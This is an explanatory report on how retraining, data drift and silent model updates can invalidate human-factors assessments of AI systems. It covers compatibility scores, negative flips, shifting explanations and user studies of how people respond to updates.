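# Keeping human-factors assessments valid when AI systems are retrained and their behaviour drifts

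## What does a human-factors assessment show, and why can an update undo it?

Human factors is the study of how people's abilities, limits and habits affect their work with equipment and software. A human-factors assessment tests how well people can understand, use and supervise a system in their actual work. Many such systems now contain artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a program may mark suspicious spots on a medical scan, rank repair jobs by urgency or draft a reply to a customer, and a person then accepts, corrects or discards the output. Assessors check whether people know what the system is doing, rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

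Accuracy alone does not make an AI system usable or safe. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report written largely with military systems in mind, describes a program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The program matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers discovered only once they went there. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was inattentive. According to *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023), the designers had chosen not to alert the driver when the vision software had trouble identifying a possible threat, and they had given the car no way of detecting a distracted driver.

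### What assessors measure, and how

Some measures concern the individual, including workload, which is the mental effort the job takes, and situation awareness, which is the person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. To find out how well people understand an AI system, researchers interview them, have them think aloud, or show them a case and ask what the system will do with it. They usually measure trust with rating scales. Other measures concern the person and the system together. These cover how they divide the tasks, how well they coordinate, how good the joint result is and how long it takes. The National Academies committee points out that a person with AI support can do worse than the same person without it, so assessors cannot infer the joint result from how the person and the system each perform alone. The committee also found a growing number of competing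 methods for measuring trust and understanding, whose reliability and validity have not yet been established.

For the running of a test, medicine offers an unusually explicit recipe. In the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers finish development with a test in which

- the participants represent the people who will use the device,
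- they perform every critical task, meaning every task where a mistake could cause serious harm,
- the user interface is the final design, and
- the conditions are realistic enough to stand for actual use.

The agency wants at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so testing a device for both nurses and patients requires at least 30. Observers watch them work and note errors and close calls. They then ask about knowledge that observation would not reveal, such as whether a nurse knows where the device is unsafe to use, and interview each participant at the end. The interviews cannot replace observation, because a participant may make several errors and notice none of them. Thinking aloud is useful in earlier studies but is not allowed here, because people do not work that way.

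Participants should also receive the same training as real users, and some time should pass before the test, because people forget. The FDA regards the test as invalid if the training differs from what real users will receive. The FDA's revised *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) replaced the 2016 text in August 2026. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL, describes the revision as mostly a harmonisation of terms that leaves the core expectations for testing unchanged.

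These conditions are all meant to let the manufacturer generalise from the test to actual use. They also limit the result to people like the participants, with similar training, doing those tasks with that design.

### Mental models, trust and reliance

People who work with a system over time form a mental model of what it does and where it tends to be right or wrong. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) draws on a distinction between functional mental models, which represent how someone could use the system, and structural ones, which describe how it works. An update can affect one without the other. If a company replaces the AI model but keeps the same interface, users still know which buttons to press, but their understanding of how the system works may now be wrong.

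Trust is a user's belief that the system will perform well. Reliance is whether the user accepts or overrules its output. Reliance is calibrated, or "appropriate" as many researchers call it, when the user accepts the output where it is right and overrules it where it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe the two ways reliance can be miscalibrated, which are over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting good advice). They also explain why counting how often people agree with the system is not an adequate measure. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95 times in 100 will score well without having shown any ability to tell good advice from bad. If the system later makes more errors, that person will accept those too.

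Feedback strongly affects whether people learn to rely less on a bad system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an AI assistant, and then answer those five again. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on assistants that had always been right 67% of the time and on assistants that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, a good record gave assistants no advantage. Those that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for those that had always been right.

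How much people rely on a source of help can also differ from how much they trust it. The eight graduate students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) had a low opinion of AI's accuracy but used it heavily because they could ask it questions at any hour without being judged. They avoided asking their teaching assistants, although they trusted them.

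A trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about behaviour, and an assessor who repeats only the questionnaire after an update could miss a serious change in what users do. Raees and Papangelis take a similar view of trust measures in general. However, 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, so the studies give less guidance on professionals who have spent years learning a system's quirks.

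### How a system changes after the test

An update here means any change to a deployed system that can alter its outputs or what those outputs mean to users. The most familiar kind is periodic retraining, in which developers replace the model with one trained on newer data. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes two ways of organising it. In "conventional" updating, developers act when users complain or an occasional audit finds a problem. In "dynamic" updating, they monitor performance continuously but still release each new version as a separate event. Either way, assessors can test a fixed version with people before it goes into service.

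With online learning, the model changes continually from the data it receives in use, so by the time the last of 15 participants has finished, the system may differ from the one the first participant used. Hatherley's "continuous" updating, in which new data feeds back into the model in a permanent loop, is close to this.

Many organisations use a hosted AI model, which they reach over the internet and which runs on another company's computers. That company can replace or adjust the model. The hospital or bank that carried out the assessment may have no say in when this happens, and unless the provider announces the change, the first sign of it may be an odd answer.

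Then there is drift, a gradual change in the incoming data, in the relation between data and outcome, or in the system's behaviour. It needs no update at all. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, define the main kinds of change in the data, which they call shifts:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as when a model that learned from younger patients meets older ones.
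- **Label shift:** the outcome becomes more or less common but looks the same when it occurs, as when a disease is more frequent at one hospital than at another and causes identical symptoms at both.
- **Concept shift** (also "concept drift"): the relation between input and outcome itself changes, for instance because doctors now treat the condition differently.

Butler and colleagues write that several of these usually happen together in healthcare. The causes are often mundane, such as new staff, new scanners or a new protocol. Sometimes the definition of the predicted outcome changes. For example, the criteria for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, changed from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. A model built on the old records would keep predicting sepsis under the old definition, but a doctor would naturally read its output using the new one. Updating other software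 can have a similar effect. Hatherley gives the example of a hospital that changes its record-keeping system, so the diagnostic model receives the same information in a format it handles badly.

### Evidence about a pairing

An assessment supports a claim about particular users working with a particular version of the system. A change in either the users or the system can make that claim invalid, even if the change is an improvement.

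Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans with the help of a detection program. The program gets all ten scans from an old machine wrong and the other 90 right. The radiologist has learned this, so she reads the old machine's scans without the program and gets them right. Together they get all 100 right, and an assessor would correctly report calibrated reliance. The developer then retrains the program. The new version gets all of the old machine's scans right but six of the others wrong, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. The radiologist still reads the old machine's scans unaided and accepts the program's six errors on the others, so their joint accuracy falls from 100% to 94%.

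The numbers are invented and much tidier than real ones, but they show that the damage depends on the user as well as the update. A radiologist who had never noticed the problem with the old machine, and accepted every output, would have gone from 90% to 94%, just as the program did. Testing the program alone could not reveal which users the new version would help and which it would harm.

To the user, such a change may look like a contradiction. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters a patient's details and receives one diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same relevant details for a second patient and receives a different one. The newer diagnosis may not be better, and the doctor may be unable to tell why it changed, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. He also describes two hospitals that each retrain their copy of a system on local data. The copies diverge, and a doctor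 who works at both hospitals will get different answers under the same product name. This matters to anyone who assesses a system at one site and deploys it at several, because an assessment at one hospital is evidence about that hospital's copy.

Users and their working conditions change too. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, apply a nine-level scale of how ready a system is for its users to a model that ranks maintenance jobs. They note that workflows, teams, procedures and operating conditions keep changing around such a model, so an earlier assessment may no longer reflect how people use the system. They argue from an illustrative case and do not measure how quickly this happens. For example, new employees may not have learned what the tested staff knew. If a manager shortens the training course, staff no longer match the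 test participants in training, the one respect on which the FDA insists. Experienced operators may also grow complacent about a system that seldom fails.

Sometimes an AI system changes how its users behave. The National Academies committee cites an experiment in which an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time, the humans also volunteered less, and coordination got worse. Where users' feedback trains the model, their changed habits can change the system in turn, and *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to plan for both effects.

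Many updates don't void an assessment because they change nothing that a user would notice or act on. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, Fiala and Maiorana (2026), two FDA staff members, give the example of a lesion-detection algorithm that changes while its interface stays the same. The agency expects no new human-factors test data for that change. This is reasonable if users have learned only the interface, but the imaginary radiologist had also learned where the program fails.

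### Two meanings of "alignment"

Yalim and Handley call what is at risk here "human-system alignment", which includes trust calibration, interpretability and task allocation. In this literature, human-AI alignment means the fit between a system's behaviour and its users' expectations, understanding and tasks. Elsewhere in AI research, "alignment" usually means whether an AI pursues the goals its makers intended. *SPEAR* (2026) attempts to connect the two discussions. It treats interface features such as clarification, correction and explanation as the means by which people negotiate, maintain and repair alignment after deployment.

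The distinction matters because an update can damage one kind of alignment and leave the other intact. After retraining, the radiologist's program had the same goal, to find what is on the scan, and was better at it, but its fit with the radiologist was worse. A system with a badly chosen goal may also behave so consistently that its users learn when to ignore it.

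## What changes in a model when it is retrained or keeps learning?

Like the radiologist's program, a retrained model can be more accurate overall and still get some cases wrong that the old version got right. Researchers call these new errors, or negative flips. The way developers train models can cause them even when nothing is wrong with the new data.

Take a model that estimates the probability *p* that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that turn inputs into a prediction, so as to make a "loss" as small as possible. The loss measures the model's total error on the training cases. For yes-or-no predictions a common choice is the log loss, which for each patient is

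L = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is 1 if the patient did come back and 0 if not. As Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out, this formula contains only the true outcome and the model's confidence. The earlier version's answers appear nowhere in it, so training gives no extra weight to a case that users have come to expect the system to get right.

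Suppose two patients both came back. The old model gave them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.80, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it was right about both. The retrained model gives them 0.45 and 0.98. The loss rises by 0.201 for the first patient and falls by 0.203 for the second, so the total is slightly lower. The new model is therefore better by the only measure that training uses, even though it is now wrong about the first patient and still right about the second.

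The same weights serve every case, so a change that helps with one group of patients also moves the boundary between "yes" and "no" for others. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes much of this problem in classification to thin margins, where correct answers lie so close to the boundary that a slight shift can overturn them. The risk is greatest when an update adds new categories. Hatherley cites research in which additional training data lowered overall accuracy or accuracy for the worst-served group, and other work in which changing only the order of the training data produced a substantially different model.

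### The compatibility score

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to the people who work with a model. For an old version h1 and a new version h2, they define the compatibility score as

C(h1, h2) = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that h1 gets right).

A score C of 1 means the new version makes no new errors, and a score of 0 means it fails on everything the old version got right. The new-error rate is 1 − C.

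For example, suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. Its replacement gets 850 right but makes errors on 60 cases that the old model got right. It keeps 740 of the old model's 800 right answers, so C = 740/800 = 0.925. It also corrects 110 of the old model's 200 mistakes, for a net gain of 50 right answers. If these are yes-or-no predictions, 170 answers have changed. Prediction churn, the share of answers that change in any direction, is therefore 17%, although accuracy has risen by only five percentage points.

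The two accuracy figures are not enough to calculate C. Anywhere from none to all of the new model's 150 mistakes could be new errors, so C could be anything from 0.81 to 1.

The average can also hide where the new errors are. If all 60 fall among 150 older patients, of whom the old model got 140 right, that group's score is 80/140 = 0.57, while the score for everyone else is 1. The new model gets at most 90 of the older patients right, so accuracy for them drops from 93% to 60% or less. Bansal and colleagues describe a doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a readmission model on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a more accurate model that errs on those patients.

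The score gives every right answer equal weight, whether or not anyone relied on it. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a "locally compatible" update, which preserves the right answers in cases where a particular user trusts the system. This is closer to what a human-factors assessor cares about, but it requires knowing each user's mental model. To calculate C, a developer only has to run both versions on the same labelled cases. The score also leaves out corrections. Even if C is 1, a user may keep overruling the system where it has improved, as the radiologist did with the old machine's scans.

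### What researchers have measured

Bansal and colleagues took the first measurements of this score in 2019. They trained models on 200 examples and new ones on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The models predicted whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would fail to repay or a patient would die in hospital. For each task, the researchers tried logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network. In all six pairs, the new model ranked cases by risk better than the old one, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Both extremes came from the hospital data, with the lowest from logistic regression and the highest from the neural network, so the score depended heavily on the type of model.

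These figures probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary retraining. A model trained on 200 examples gets many cases right by luck, and there is no reason why a better model should preserve those lucky answers. Retraining a model on five years of records plus the latest three months changes the training data much less than 25-fold. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, C would equal the new version's accuracy, which is a useful baseline for all of these figures.

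Newer measurements come from real releases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and writing assistants. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions in five updates of fairly small, publicly downloadable models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The table gives the range over the five updates, with C calculated from the paper's new-error rates.

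| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | New-error rate | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% | 0.71–0.75 |
| GPQA (hard multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% | 0.53–0.71 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% | 0.76–0.97 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% | 0.45–0.95 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% | 0.75–0.90 |
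| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% | 0.86–0.90 |

On MATH, the Mistral update raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but the new version failed more than half of the problems the old one got right. Chance also explains some of these losses, especially on GPQA, where the models did little better than guessing among four options. But chance can't explain all of the losses on the school mathematics test, where the new Mistral model failed 132 of the 559 problems the old one got right, even though overall accuracy rose by 12.7 points.

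Sheng and Lu tested whether a model's low confidence in a case predicts a new error there after an update. They used a scale where 0.5 means that low confidence predicts new errors no better than chance and 1 means that it predicts them perfectly. The results were 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The HumanEval samples were small, with 10 to 17 new errors per update. Still, rechecking only the cases where the old model was unsure looks like a poor safeguard for programming tasks.

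Commercial chatbots may answer the same question differently each time, so a right answer before an update and a wrong one after it could be chance. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall passed a statistical test. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three tests, yet 5.0% of the knowledge questions, 6.0% of the mathematics problems and 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks got reliably worse. These are shares of all questions, so they are not directly comparable with the new-error rates above. Xu and Wu also chose tests on which the models still had room to improve, and performance on easier work might change less.

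They then checked how well a single answer to each question from each model would have detected these losses. Across all nine comparisons (three tests for each of three pairs of versions), single answers showed 175 apparent new errors, but the newer version was reliably worse on only 87 of those questions. Single answers also missed 115 of the 202 questions on which it was reliably worse. An organisation that asks its usual questions only once after an update will therefore raise false alarms and overlook most of the real losses.

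How much a loss matters may depend on whether a person or a program reads the output. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when marking allowed differences in format. A person might barely notice a change in format, but a program that expects an exact layout would fail.

The effect of replacing a model also depends on the instructions an organisation has written for it. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how relevant a text passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with the human grades on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions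 but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Moving from version 3.1 to 3.5 of Google's Gemini Flash Lite improved agreement, but the newer model still misjudged 5.7% of the cases the older one had judged correctly. Yu and colleagues attribute such losses to changes in how the models judged, including stricter readings of the criteria, too much weight on particular aspects and superficial keyword matching. The system an assessor tests therefore includes the instructions, which can work less well with a provider's new model even if nobody has changed them.

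### Scores, cut-offs and explanations

Users learn which answers a system gets right, how much to trust a score of 0.9, how long the list of alerts usually is and which factors tend to drive a result. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) therefore also count changes to thresholds, calibration, data processing and interfaces as updates.

A decision threshold turns a score into an action. Suppose a hospital program raises an alert when a patient's risk score reaches 0.30. If retraining lowers one patient's score from 0.32 to 0.28, the alert disappears even though the estimated risk has changed little. If the hospital instead keeps the model and lowers the threshold to 0.25, nurses get more alerts, and a larger share of them may be false. Recalibration changes the scores themselves so that they match observed frequencies more closely. A nurse may have learned to discount a score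 of 0.8 because only about half of the patients who receive it deteriorate. After recalibration, about 80% of patients with that score may deteriorate, so she would underestimate their risk if she kept discounting it.

Many programs show staff a ranking, in which a patient can move because other patients' scores have changed. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines updates that add a kind of data available for only some patients, such as the result of a test that doctors order when they suspect something. It uses a version of Ötleş and colleagues' compatibility score for rankings. For two patients with different outcomes whom the old model ranked in the right order, the score is the probability that the new model also ranks them correctly. In three simulated updates on 78,475 emergency visits, patients without the new data were re-ranked more than ordinary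 retraining would explain, but only when the new data improved prediction. The effect did not appear with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. The update that improved prediction also moved patients without the new data down the alert lists. A seriously ill patient who has not yet been tested could therefore drop off the list for reasons that do not appear in their own record.

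New software around a model, like the changed record-keeping system in Hatherley's example, can alter the model's output even when its weights stay the same. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (Ong, Struyven and colleagues, 2026) shows one eye scan exported in three file formats. The images differ only slightly in their pixels, but a program that traces the layers of the eye traces one correctly, breaks up the retina in another and fails to trace a membrane properly in the third.

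Explanations can shift too. Many systems show users how much each input contributed to a result, a figure called a feature attribution. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, measure the change by subtraction. For each input, their tool replaces the actual value with a typical one and records how far the model's score drops. It does this for both versions and subtracts the old attributions from the new. It then checks, among other things,

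- how large the differences are,
- whether the ten most important inputs are still the same, and
- whether the attributions change most where the outputs change most.

Hemmat and Fatemi tested it on 45 pairs of models, using five standard methods and three small datasets. Changing only how a model searched its stored examples left the ten most important inputs identical. Deepening the trees in a model for breast cancer data redistributed importance among the inputs more than any other change. In some pairs, the attributions changed a good deal, but these changes were only weakly related to changes in the outputs. They class such updates as risky. A user of such a system could not reliably judge how much its answers had changed from how much its explanations had changed.

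The tool takes little computing power to run, but it would need more testing before an assessor could rely on it. The models in each pair differed in their settings, and no pair represented the common case of the same model retrained on newer data. The datasets had 178 to 1,797 examples, and the tests included no language models. For random forests, which showed the largest average shifts, the attributions did not add up well to the actual change in output, so this way of explaining them may be misleading. Hemmat and Fatemi offer cut-offs for "benign" and "risky" updates as engineering defaults and leave their calibration to future studies with people. Nobody yet knows how large a difference has to be before a user notices it or acts on it.

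Retraining can also invalidate counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed a result, for example "the bank would have approved this loan if you had owed less". Suppose a bank's model approves anyone whose income minus half their debt is at least 30, in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 32 and a debt of 10 scores 27, and the bank tells her that she would qualify with a debt of 4. She spends a year paying her debt down to that level. Meanwhile, the bank retrains the model, which now subtracts 0.8 of the debt instead of half, so she scores 28.8 and the bank turns her down again. Ferrario and Hatherley point to a line of research on this loss of validity, and add that it concerns advice about individual decisions. A new counterfactual from the retrained model would give the applicant a target debt of 2.5, but it would not explain to the loan officer why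 last year's answer no longer holds.

### Models that keep learning in use

Periodic retraining gives developers two fixed versions to compare. A model that learns online has no separate releases and may change within days, so developers have to save copies at intervals and run them on the same set of cases to calculate a compatibility score.

The score depends on which versions are compared. Suppose that each week a model loses 1% of the original right answers it still gets right, and never regains them. Every weekly comparison would score about 0.99, which looks harmless, but after a year the score against the version that people were tested on would be about 0.59. Real losses accumulate less regularly, because later changes may undo earlier ones. In Xu and Wu's mathematics test, 6% of problems got reliably worse from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 15% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 5% were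 reliably worse when GPT-5.6 Sol was compared directly with GPT-5.4. Scores between neighbouring versions, whether good or bad, therefore don't show how far the system has moved from the last assessed version.

Models that learn in small steps are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on a European Commission website, contrasts small updates with retraining from scratch, which costs more but avoids the biases that build up over many updates. According to the text, many organisations combine the two, with a full retraining every month or year and smaller updates when something is urgent. Some set up their monitoring software to start retraining automatically, so even the staff who run the system may not know in advance that it will change.

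Copies of one product can also diverge, as at the two hospitals Hatherley describes. He calls one system's change over time "diachronic evolution" and differences between copies at different sites "synchronic variation", terms from his 2023 paper with Sparrow. Copies diverge only if each site updates its own and the copies learn from different data, or from the same data in a different order. Hospitals with different patients can easily meet that condition. The compatibility score also applies here, with one hospital's copy as h1 and another's as h2. A low score would mean that experience gained at one hospital may mislead a doctor at the other, even if both copies are equally accurate.

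Online learning can still be a good choice. Ong and colleagues cite a study of AI that checks breathing-tube placement on chest X-rays, in which continual learning generalised better than occasional retraining, and both did better than leaving the original model unchanged.

### How little is known in medicine

Ong and colleagues argue that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining. Finance and retail companies routinely track versions and retrain their models, but they share little of what they learn. Medical researchers may see more reward in building a new model than in maintaining an old one. Ong and colleagues list basic questions that remain open: how many new examples retraining needs, how it affects fairness between groups of patients, how to predict that a model will deteriorate, and how bad its performance should get before someone retrains it.

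They describe two cases from their own work. One model outlined the choroid, a layer of blood vessels at the back of the eye. It worked well in healthy eyes but made serious errors in eyes with age-related macular degeneration, in one example mistaking a swelling caused by the disease for the choroid. The team retrained it on newly labelled scans of diseased eyes, and the result is much better in the example they show. They do not report how many healthy eyes the new version still gets right, and they list the risk that retraining worsens performance on those eyes as a question for research. The other model, almost ten years old, failed on scans from devices it had not been trained on. The researchers used it to label the new scans and trained a successor on those labels, which saves experts' time but relies on labels from a model that was making mistakes.

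The data needed for a closer check are often missing. Ong and colleagues cite a review of approved AI tools for eye images, in which only 52% of the clinical studies reported patients' ages, 51% their sex and 21% their ethnicity. Without ages, nobody could have found the group of older patients whose score was 0.57.

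## How do people respond when a system they know has changed?

A compatibility score measures how many of a system's correct answers become wrong after an update. The resulting harm depends on whether users notice the new errors and adapt, carry on as before, or lose trust in a system that has improved. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with paid online participants, and some from people who were already using a system when it changed.

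### A sorting game with an update halfway

Bansal and colleagues tested the radiologist's problem directly with a game. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account by members of the team, describes the game as an assembly line. Online workers worked with an AI called Marvin to label objects as "defective" or "not defective". In each round Marvin recommended a label, and the worker either accepted it or checked the object instead. The objects were abstract, so no one had expertise in the task. But workers could learn Marvin's error boundary, the line between the objects it gets right and those it gets wrong.

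Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and checking earned nothing. With these payoffs, accepting is better than checking only if the recommendation is more than 80% likely to be right. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round. A worker whose mental model was good enough to tell exactly which objects Marvin got wrong would check those, accept the rest and earn an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round.

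The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, the researchers brought in a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. They compared three error boundaries for the second half: the old one, with no update; a compatible one, with fewer errors and no new ones; and an incompatible one, with errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. Compatible updates improved the joint performance of worker and AI, but incompatible updates made it worse than no update, even though the AI was more accurate. Performance dropped after the change and levelled off again as workers learned the new boundary.

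The table shows how large the drop can be. It gives average earnings per round in cents, calculated for a worst case in which the incompatible version errs only on objects the worker had learned to accept.

| What the worker does | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Checks only what the old version got wrong | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
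| Checks only what the current version gets wrong | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The figure is 0.2 because the worker still accepts 80% of the objects, but Marvin is now right on only 65% and wrong on the other 15% (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2). She would now do better to ignore what she had learned and accept every recommendation. A colleague who never learned anything gains a cent a round from the same update.

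In this worst case, the compatibility score is 65/80, or 0.81. The new version gets wrong 19% of the cases the old one got right, but the worker loses 94% of her earnings, because accepting a wrong answer costs her four times what accepting a right one earns. Where mistakes do more harm, far fewer new errors would do as much damage. If accepting a wrong answer did 99 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, a score of 0.99 would wipe out the benefit for a user who kept her old habits.

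Relearning is also slow to pay off. Once the worker knows the new boundary, she earns 0.2 cents a round more than she would have without the update. Each round she plays with her old mental model costs her 3 cents, and she needs 15 rounds to earn that back. With 75 rounds left, she would have to relearn everything within four rounds to end the game better off than without the update. Real workers learn gradually, and the boundaries in the experiment may have been less unfavourable than this, but the arithmetic helps explain why a five-point gain in accuracy did not make up for the disruption.

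### Same answers, different reasons

Marvin gave no reasons for its recommendations. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested what happens when only the reasons change. Participants judged 30 cases with help from an AI. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with the two facts that had counted most towards it, and then gave a final answer. After 15 cases, the researchers told participants that the AI was being updated.

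In the second half, everyone saw the same cases with the same recommendations, but the explanations differed. One group saw the two facts that the old model would have highlighted. A second group usually saw one of those facts replaced, and a third nearly always saw both replaced. Any difference between the groups in this half would therefore come from the explanations alone.

The first experiment was about whether mushrooms are poisonous, a subject most people know little about. Among its 361 valid participants, those who saw different explanations tended to notice the change, but Wang and Yin found no reliable effect on trust, satisfaction or reliance.

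The next experiments used loans, where most people have some idea of what matters. In a pilot study, 184 people rated a borrower's income, credit score and loan amount as relevant to the risk of default, and the borrower's state of residence and the month the loan was issued as irrelevant. In one experiment, with 394 valid participants, the AI began with irrelevant reasons and the update brought in relevant ones. In the other, with 412, the AI began with relevant reasons and the update brought in irrelevant ones.

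The table compares the group whose explanations changed most with the group whose explanations stayed the same. The figures are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Effect of the new explanations | All participants | Those who had understood the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, when reasons became more sensible | +0.27 (−0.004 to 0.53) | +0.52 (0.07 to 0.97) |
| Trust, when reasons became less sensible | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.015) | −0.52 (−0.90 to −0.10) |
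| Satisfaction, when reasons became more sensible | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | +0.69 (0.22 to 1.14) |
| Satisfaction, when reasons became less sensible | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) | −0.61 (−0.98 to −0.20) |

For the whole sample, both intervals for trust just include zero. The effects are clearer among participants who correctly answered three questions about how the old model worked. These participants were a minority in every experiment (98, 112 and 120 people), although Wang and Yin chose first 15 cases that repeated just three simple patterns. An average over all users can hide a strong reaction among those who know the system best.

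Reliance, measured as the share of cases in which the final answer matched the AI's, did not change reliably in any of the experiments. Wang and Yin deliberately made the changes in explanation drastic, and they argue that subtler ones are unlikely to have more effect. That seems reasonable for tasks like these. But participants never found out whether the AI had been right, and they earned a bonus of at most 4 cents per correct answer, so they had little reason to change their habits. The measure also counts agreement with right and wrong recommendations alike, which is the weakness Raees and Papangelis point out.

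After an update like the ones in the loan experiments, a trust questionnaire could raise a false alarm by showing a drop in trust when people still accepted as many recommendations as before.

The experiments also showed a bias in favour of updates. Among participants who had understood the old model, those who thought the explanations had changed more also believed the new version was more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect a new version to be better, as advertisements for new products usually promise. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, also found that people often assumed an update had helped.

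### When nobody announces the change

In both the mushroom and the loan experiments, participants knew the system had been updated, but users of a hosted model may not know. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people can notice a change by themselves. Their 252 online participants tried to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. For each of eight searches, facial recognition software produced a list of similar faces, and participants decided which, if any, showed the same person. Each search used one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021, chosen at random without telling participants which.

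The older model returned 378 faces on average, while the newer one returned only 20 and ranked the correct matches much higher. After each search, participants saw the number of results for that search and the previous one side by side, and said whether the model had changed. They were right 49% of the time, which is about chance level. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and 62% of cases where it had not.

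Participants sensed that the newer model was better, rating its accuracy at 34 on average on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the older one. But they could not tell whether a good or bad set of results came from a different model or a different photograph. This is a problem for any plan that depends on users to report silent updates, because they may report changes that never happened about as often as real ones.

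The update probably helped a good deal, although Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model barely improved the joint result. Participants found 63% of the true matches in the newer model's lists and 56% of those in the older model's, but these figures leave out true matches that the model failed to list. In the researchers' own benchmark, the newer model retrieved 76% of all true matches and the older one 54%. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate that people would find 48% of all true matches with the newer model and 30% with the older one. The update did little to make people better at judging the faces they were shown. With either model, about 81% of the matches they chose were correct, and they picked a wrong face about a quarter of the time when the list contained no true match.

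The newer model also changed how people worked. They spent about 17 seconds less on each search, looked through fewer results, and were more inclined to declare a match. Their beliefs about the model had much less effect. Those who thought it had changed looked through about two more results on average but otherwise behaved much the same. To find out whether an update has changed how people work, an assessor should therefore look at records of the work before asking the people who do it.

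The second part of the research followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits. The site had added the newer model and let users switch between the two. They knew that one model was new but had no details of how it differed. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs and kept a diary. They preferred the newer model for 54 photographs, the older one for 27, and both for 19.

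Users who preferred the older model were sometimes right about its merits. In one case, the older model ranked the right face second, while the newer one left it out. One user enjoyed searching through long lists, and another gave up after the first 50 faces. Accuracy alone would not have predicted either reaction.

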